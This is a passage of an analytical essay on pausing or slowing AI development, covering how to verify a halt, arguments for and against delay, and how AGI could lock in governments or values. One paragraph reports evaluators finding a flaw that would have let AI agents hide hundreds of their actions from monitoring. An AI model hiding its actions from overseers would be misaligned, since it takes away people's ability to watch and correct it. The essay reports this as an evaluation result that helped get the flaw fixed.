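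The year's events fit Dafoe's conditional view of competition better than a flat claim that restraint is impossible. Companies held back when it delayed them by only a few weeks and an accident had given them a good reason, but none accepted a loss large enough to put it permanently behind.

### What a partial pause buys

Suppose the leading developers stop and others carry on. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI that anyone has, stays where it is until the nearest developer who didn't stop catches up. After that, this developer moves the frontier forward. If everyone who continues keeps their usual pace, the delay is

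delay = the length of the pause or the lead over the nearest developer who continues, whichever is shorter.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones. If all the closed developers paused for 12 months and the open developers kept going, open models would reach today's frontier after four months and advance beyond it for the other eight. The next generation of AI would arrive about four months late, and the companies that had paused would be eight months behind.

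| Nearest developer who keeps going | How far behind it is | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading American company | Say, 2 months | 2 months |
| Open developers | 4 months | 4 months |
| Chinese developers | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | At most 6 to 12 months |
| Nobody | – | 12 months |

The figure for Chinese developers comes from Amodei, who also says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His figure for China is an upper limit, so it doesn't conflict with Epoch's estimate, and many of the best open models are Chinese. The table also shows why a delay by Anthropic alone has so little effect. If its closest rival were three weeks behind, a six-week pause would delay the frontier by three weeks, and if the rival were already ahead, the pause wouldn't delay it at all.

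Slowing down causes the same total delay as stopping, but spreads it over a longer period. If a leader that is nine months ahead halves its speed, its rival catches up after 18 months. By then the leader has made nine months of progress instead of 18, so the frontier is again nine months behind where it would have been.

On these assumptions, Amodei's second step can't deliver the extra year or two he hopes for. An agreement among companies in democracies would gain at most the length of their lead over China, which by his own figures is rarely more than a year. To gain two years, he would need China to slow down too, willingly or because export controls left it without enough chips.

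Several of the assumptions could be wrong, and they don't all err in the same direction.

Followers may depend on the leaders. Companies can train a model on the answers of a better one (distillation) and copy techniques already shown to work. If the leaders stopped releasing models and publishing research, the others might find going first much slower than catching up. Open developers might also lack the money to train anything far beyond today's frontier. In either case, a 12-month pause could delay the frontier by much more than four months.

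But a pause might make followers faster. Investors and frustrated engineers could move to developers still working. If the open developers sped up by half, they would close a four-month gap in under three months. By the end of the year they would have made 18 months of progress at the old pace, putting the frontier two months further along than if nobody had paused.

A pause can also be less complete than it looks. If companies kept buying chips, they could train a larger model as soon as the pause ended and recover some of the lost time. During the pause, they could also continue small experiments, as Anthropic is doing, or use powerful models in secret while delaying their release. The four-month figure is an average gap on tests, so it may understate the gap in skills that tests measure badly.

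A four-month delay might still be worthwhile if it came just before a dangerous step and researchers had a clear plan for using it. But it would be far too short to create new political institutions. People who want time to decide what humanity should become would need a much broader agreement.

### How could anyone check a halt?

A broader agreement would require each side to know that the others had stopped. Proposals for verifying an international halt mostly start with hardware, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A typical scheme would work like this:

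1. Governments agree on a limit to the computing power that anyone can use to train a model.
2. They register large data centres and compare the number of chips with manufacturers' sales records.
3. Inspectors, or devices attached to the chips, check that nobody is running a forbidden training job.
4. Investigators look for undeclared sites through power use, imports, satellite images and reports from employees.
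5. Governments lower the limit as better methods make it possible to do more with fewer chips.

The last step is the hardest to maintain. Suppose that today a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips, and that improved methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, 3,700 chips would be enough. Inspectors might easily overlook a site that small, and a limit that low would cover more ordinary scientific and commercial computing. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose efficient model in early 2025 showed how quickly such a limit can become outdated. He also thinks electricity use is a poor signal, because a government can attribute it to cloud services, scientific computing or cryptocurrency.

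He concludes that AI is "fundamentally unverifiable". That is too strong for the next few years, since he lists chip controls, which he discusses as a way to enforce limits, among the most feasible measures. Better methods would weaken these controls over time, but controls that worked for five years could still allow a five-year halt.

Embedded evaluators could check things that chip counts don't show, such as whether a company is quietly using a new model for research. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In an early success for the idea, METR and another group, Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't confirmed this by late October.

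The evaluators may be seeing less than the companies promised. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but reports that the companies haven't given evaluators everything an employee could see, to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that an uncooperative company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. These problems would be worse between rival states. A government would have to trust foreign inspectors in its data centres not to steal its most valuable software, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had hidden another site.

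Supporters of an international halt accept that it would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, and creating surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they think continuing the race would be worse. Dasdan considers going further by putting all advanced AI development into one international project, a kind of singleton for AI, but he warns that this might be worse than the race if the wrong people controlled it.

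### The case against slowing

The simplest argument against slowing AI is that people would wait longer for its benefits, and some would die before they arrived. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about six million more deaths.

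The same arithmetic can justify delay. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of one percentage point would save eight million lives on average. So anyone who thinks a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk by that much should accept the delay, even if they care only about people alive today. People who think the risk is negligible, or that the time would be wasted, should reject it. A mild slowdown would probably also lead to fewer than six million deaths a year, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using the models they already have. Mikhailov says most business customers aren't using the newest models anyway.

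Another objection is that careful developers who slow down would lose influence to careless ones. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the finance company Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would just give ground to whoever kept pushing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew that contrast in its headline when OpenAI paused in August. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max because of pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article also gives a more encouraging example, the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California where biologists agreed on precautions for DNA research, but they were scientific rivals without billions of dollars at stake.

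This objection is much stronger against a pause by one company than against a halt that includes everyone. Amodei uses a version of it when he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other reasons for continuing, AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain even if China agreed to stop. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is so confident about safety, or why he expects Anthropic to notice and stop if he turns out to be wrong.

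Smaller companies complain instead that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open AI models and is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone had to freeze, whoever had the best model that day would dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress. Mikhailov adds that the leaders have a financial reason to want a slowdown, since they could earn more from their existing models without spending billions on new ones.

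If only the leading AI companies pause, their rivals can catch up, but if a law makes every company pause, the leaders keep their advantage for as long as the law lasts. A lasting slowdown would probably require such a law, so the public would need some say over the leading companies to keep a few firms from deciding what happens next.

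## Could the loss be reversed, and at what cost?

A pause in AI development, however long, would not restore any influence people had already lost. Suppose people make 90 per cent of the important decisions in an economy, AI makes the rest, and the human share falls by five percentage points a year. Slowing the trend might reduce the fall to two points a year. Stopping it when the share reached 40 per cent would keep the share at 40. Reversing it would require people to take back decisions that AI had been making for years.

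OpenAI's training pauses show that people can slow a technology, and the bans on human cloning suggest they can stop one before it spreads, at least for a few decades. The closest examples of a reversal are the end of CFC production and Italy's closure of its nuclear plants, where people gave up something they were already using. But substitutes let them live much as before, and they had not relied on either technology to think, work or govern for them. These cases are therefore weak evidence that people could undo the kind of loss Kulveit and colleagues describe.

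People might recover their agency without giving up the technology. Russia's serfs gained legal freedom in 1861 without going back from farming to foraging. Humanity could likewise keep its implants and AI and still gain a say over what came next. But somebody has to give up power. Competition sometimes helps people become freer. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs partly because defeat in the Crimean War had convinced him that Russia was falling behind its rivals.

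### Why it is hard to go back

A society may come to need a technology to keep its people alive. Estimates of the world's population just before farming run from about one million to ten million, and today's is more than eight billion. Even if foraging could feed ten times the highest estimate, it would support only about one in eighty of the people alive now. Small groups have given up farming. The Cheyenne left village farming to hunt bison on horseback, but there were only a few thousand of them and millions of bison. A person whose mind had been uploaded to a computer could not go back to living in their body if it had died.

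Skills also disappear when nobody uses them. In the 1980s an American plant made Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads. When the government wanted more of it around 2000, it had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers spent years relearning it, partly because their modern equipment removed an impurity that nobody in the 1980s had realised the material needed. They eventually succeeded, so people can recover a lost skill if they have enough money and time. Recovering thousands of skills at once would be much harder. AI could teach them, but people would then still depend on the systems they were trying to do without.

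Even people who could do the work again might lack the power to insist on doing it. According to Roman tradition, the common people walked out of the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the aristocrats let them elect officials to protect them. This worked because Rome needed them as soldiers. Five centuries later the emperors had professional armies, and when Tiberius moved elections from the people's assemblies to the Senate, hardly anyone resisted. Civil wars and bribery had already weakened the assemblies, so the change in the army was only part of the cause. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) that even democracies could well become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. People would then have little to withhold if they wanted their influence back.

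People might also stop wanting their agency back. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that people will one day be able to choose their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot might make himself permanently certain of his faith, and a party member might prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who chose both to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey would have no reason to undo either choice. Rulers could go further and create citizens who were certain to approve of them, so they wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

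Changed preferences are the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, because they make it unclear whether anyone should try. Most people in cities today wouldn't want to be foragers, and forcing them to live that way would take away their individual agency to correct a loss their ancestors suffered.

### How AI could make an outcome last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later actors can't change, or won't want to change, for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it, though he linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

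Riedel later wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in*, with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

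They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature can still change after that. For example, if one country came to dominate the world and its system of government kept changing, its victory could still have ruled out most of the futures that its rival would have produced.

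MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could use AGI to lock in a constitution:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It lets this AGI run the country, or designs every police and military machine to obey the constitution and to stop anyone building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
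4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

Copying makes such long periods plausible. If there are five copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. If engineers replace lost copies at the end of every year, the chance of this happening within a million years is about one in 10,000. These figures assume that the losses are independent, but a world war or a flaw shared by all the copies could destroy them together.

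No past regime has lasted nearly that long, but they all had to cope with the deaths of their leaders. Caplan notes in Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind, or train an AGI to imitate it closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

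Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is convincing about storage but less so about judgement. Its first step assumes that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody knows how to do reliably. A constitution would also have to be applied to situations its writers never imagined. The original AGI could say whether its successors had the same goals, but it might not understand the world they were dealing with. A government could therefore find that it had locked in something it did not want.

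### Why it might happen soon

MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) over how good the long-run future will be. He thinks most of that third depends on things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

His main reason is that AGI could speed up technological progress so much that many decisive changes arrive within years or decades. A country with a small lead could become far more powerful than all the others. The upheaval would give that country's leaders good reasons to tighten their control, since surveillance might be the easiest way to stop someone making a biological weapon. If technology also let them live indefinitely, even purely selfish leaders would want to stay in power forever. Groups that settled other star systems might keep them indefinitely if star systems turned out to be easy to defend.

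Leaders wouldn't need the technology for permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on, the chance that it never loses power is about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per decade, its chance of lasting even 300 years is about 4 per cent. Permanent control therefore depends on each period of control making the next one safer, which hasn't happened for most governments in history, though they didn't have AGI.

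MacAskill also points out that rulers have often tried to wipe out rival beliefs, and cites the Cathars, whose disappearance Duvenaud blamed on their own beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 that killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 none were left in Europe. If the crusade is what destroyed them, their disappearance is better evidence that powerful people suppress ideas they dislike than that the Cathars' beliefs caused them to die out.

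### The same tools could protect people

An AGI-enforced constitution could guarantee everyone the right to refuse an implant, to keep their property and to vote on what happens next. The same system, with a few clauses changed, could make everyone obey one family forever. Either result would count as a chosen future in Assadi's sense, even if only a handful of people had written the constitution.

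Even the kinder constitution would take some collective control from later generations, because they couldn't change its guarantees. People could reduce this loss by locking in a way of making decisions, such as free elections, and leaving the results open. But elections would give people little control if a government could design the voters. To protect elections, the constitution would have to limit how people create and modify minds, including their own.

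Letting one generation design the next could also entrench its moral mistakes. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and wonders if moral progress works the same way. If people in 1700 had been able to fix their descendants' opinions, they might have made acceptance of slavery permanent.

### Keeping options open

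MacAskill therefore wants people to delay decisions that would be hard to undo. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belonged to the living. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach would suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space.

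The period could also depend on how much computing has taken place. That would matter a great deal to Hanson's typical em, who would experience 20 calendar years under a law as about 20,000 years.

An expiry date on a law that gives a ruler special powers restores some freedom only if somebody is able and willing to refuse renewal. The US Congress put expiry dates on 16 sections of the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, and made 14 of them permanent in 2006, but a few of the remaining powers lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates can also weaken restraint, because competition starts again when a treaty against copying uploads expires.

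MacAskill also suggests that governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to refuse to help with a coup. They could agree not to claim resources in space until they had settled how to share them, and the rule might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. He thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want to slow down very rapid change, because they could lose their positions. He also argues that a country should prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain to an 80 per cent chance of all of it. That is sensible if the guarantee is believable, so the commitment problem that Assadi describes applies here too. MacAskill expects many of his ideas to prove misguided or even harmful.

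### Kaczynski's claim that reform cannot work

Theodore Kaczynski thought all proposals of this kind were useless and argued that only the collapse of industrial society could restore human freedom. He was a former mathematics professor who killed three people and injured 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995, and threatened more killings unless newspapers printed his manifesto. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) reconstructs and rejects his argument.

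Much of Kaczynski's argument resembles views that peaceful writers hold. He said each new technology seems worth accepting, even if together they make people less free. Cars were useful at first, but then cities grew around them and walking became difficult. Few people would refuse a genetic treatment for a hereditary disease, yet enough such treatments would turn human beings into engineered products. Groups that limit their use of technology lose out to groups that don't, so he expected the environmental movement to fail. He also claimed that no society can predict its own development well enough to control it. He concluded that people must destroy the whole system and live in small communities with nothing more advanced than water wheels and blacksmiths' tools. He thought this revolution, unlike a socialist one, would be irreversible because it would destroy the tools themselves.

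Kaczynski's own account of competition contradicts this conclusion. If industrial society collapsed everywhere and the survivors lived in small communities, some of them would start making steel, gunpowder and engines again because these are useful. By his reasoning, they would then prevail over the communities that refused. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, were descended from Polynesian farmers but had become foragers because their crops wouldn't grow there. They had also renounced war. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived with guns, killed roughly 300 of them and enslaved the rest.

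An industrial collapse could at most delay the loss of human agency, and it would do far more harm than any treaty. Rebuilding might take a very long time, because complicated technology depends on large organisations and earlier generations would have used up the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. After the western Roman Empire fell, many of its aqueducts stayed broken for centuries. But Europeans eventually built far more than the Romans had, and people after an industrial collapse would have ruins and books to learn from.

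To make the change permanent, someone would have to stop every community from rebuilding. The enforcers would need better weapons and communications than the people they policed, so they would have to keep the technology they were supposed to abolish. Kaczynski also claimed that nobody can foresee how a society will develop. If so, he had no grounds for confidence that a collapse would lead to free communities.

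Giving up modern technology would kill most of the eight billion people who depend on modern farming and medicine. Kaczynski accepted that many would suffer greatly, and thought even death was better than a long but purposeless life. Moen shows that Kaczynski reached this view by counting the harms of technology and almost none of its benefits, although life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Kaczynski said that people in simpler societies could accept disease stoically. Moen asks why people in modern societies couldn't be equally stoical about bureaucracy. He also points out that pre-industrial tribes could oppress their own members, so living in a small community would not guarantee individual agency.

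Moen still thinks some of Kaczynski's worries deserve attention, and notes that supporters of human enhancement such as Bostrom share some of them. The claim that no reform can work is too broad, as the recovery of the ozone layer shows. The claim is more plausible for technologies that give their users a large and lasting advantage over everyone else, but collapse doesn't solve the problem for those technologies either.

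### A government with no rivals

Creating a world government might be the hardest mistake to reverse, although it can seem the obvious answer if competition would defeat both isolated reforms and a return to simpler technology.

Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which Assadi quotes, explains why a worldwide tyranny could be so stable. The rulers would never see evidence that people lived better elsewhere. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would help them, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, similarly argues that no rival government could overthrow such a regime or show its subjects an example of a freer society. The subjects also couldn't "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against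 World Government* puts it, because they would have nowhere to go.

Caplan asks (Econlib, 2008) how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In his chapter, he puts the chance at 5 per cent. He would raise it to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall at all. He admits these are guesses, but they imply that lasting tyranny would be 250 times as likely if the world united as it would be if the number of countries stayed the same. The writer on The Volokh Conspiracy is somewhat less worried, and guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's creation is far below 50 per cent.

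Hanson worries instead that a world government's performance might keep getting worse, a concern Assadi mentions in a footnote. Organisms age, and buildings, legal systems, software and firms also seem to decay over time. When a firm decays, a competitor can take its customers, but a world government would have no competitor. This concern is compatible with Caplan's fear, because a government could be both incompetent and impossible to remove. AGI might preserve the government's goals for a million years without preserving its ability to achieve them.

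Refusing all world government has risks too. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. If science ever makes mass destruction that easy, he argues, civilisation will probably be devastated unless governments can stop almost anyone from attempting it and can cooperate reliably with one another. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the authorities to suspicious behaviour. A system that could catch every bomb-maker could also catch everyone organising to abolish it. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now, and he recognises how a government could abuse it.

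People may get a world government whether or not they want one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, considers a world government "inevitable". If he is right, how to design it matters more than whether to have it, and people would be wise to agree on limits to its power before it gains any. Assadi suggests that strengthening coordination between independent states may be more promising.

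### Would trying make much difference?

Assadi measures how tractable a problem is by comparing the risk if nobody makes an effort with the risk if people make the best effort they reasonably can:

tractability = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given an effort)

If an effort would cut the risk of value erosion from 40 per cent to 38 per cent, the problem's tractability is two percentage points. A smaller risk can be more tractable, as it would be if an effort could cut the risk of an engineered plague from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. This measure leaves out side effects. If reducing the risk of value erosion by two points meant creating a world government that added three points of risk of permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad, doing nothing would be better.

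Assadi expects value erosion to be less tractable than more sudden dangers. Value erosion is most likely if competition shapes history and leaders' decisions matter little. But in that case, a decision to prevent it probably won't matter much either.

| View of history | Risk with no effort | Risk with an effort | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions matter a lot | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Competition decides nearly everything | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
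| Average of the two | 45% | 42% | 3 points |

The average risk is high, and most of it comes from the view in which people can do almost nothing, while five-sixths of the benefit comes from the view in which the danger was small to begin with. Anyone who becomes more worried because they now think competition is powerful should therefore become less hopeful about fixing the problem.

This is a good reason for modesty, but it assumes that the strength of competition is fixed. MacAskill's argument suggests that competition could vary greatly in strength over time, and that a few decisions made around the arrival of AGI might have effects that no later generation could match. How much people can achieve with their best effort also depends on when they make it. An effort that would reduce the risk by three points while firms and armies still need people might not reduce it at all once they no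 longer do.
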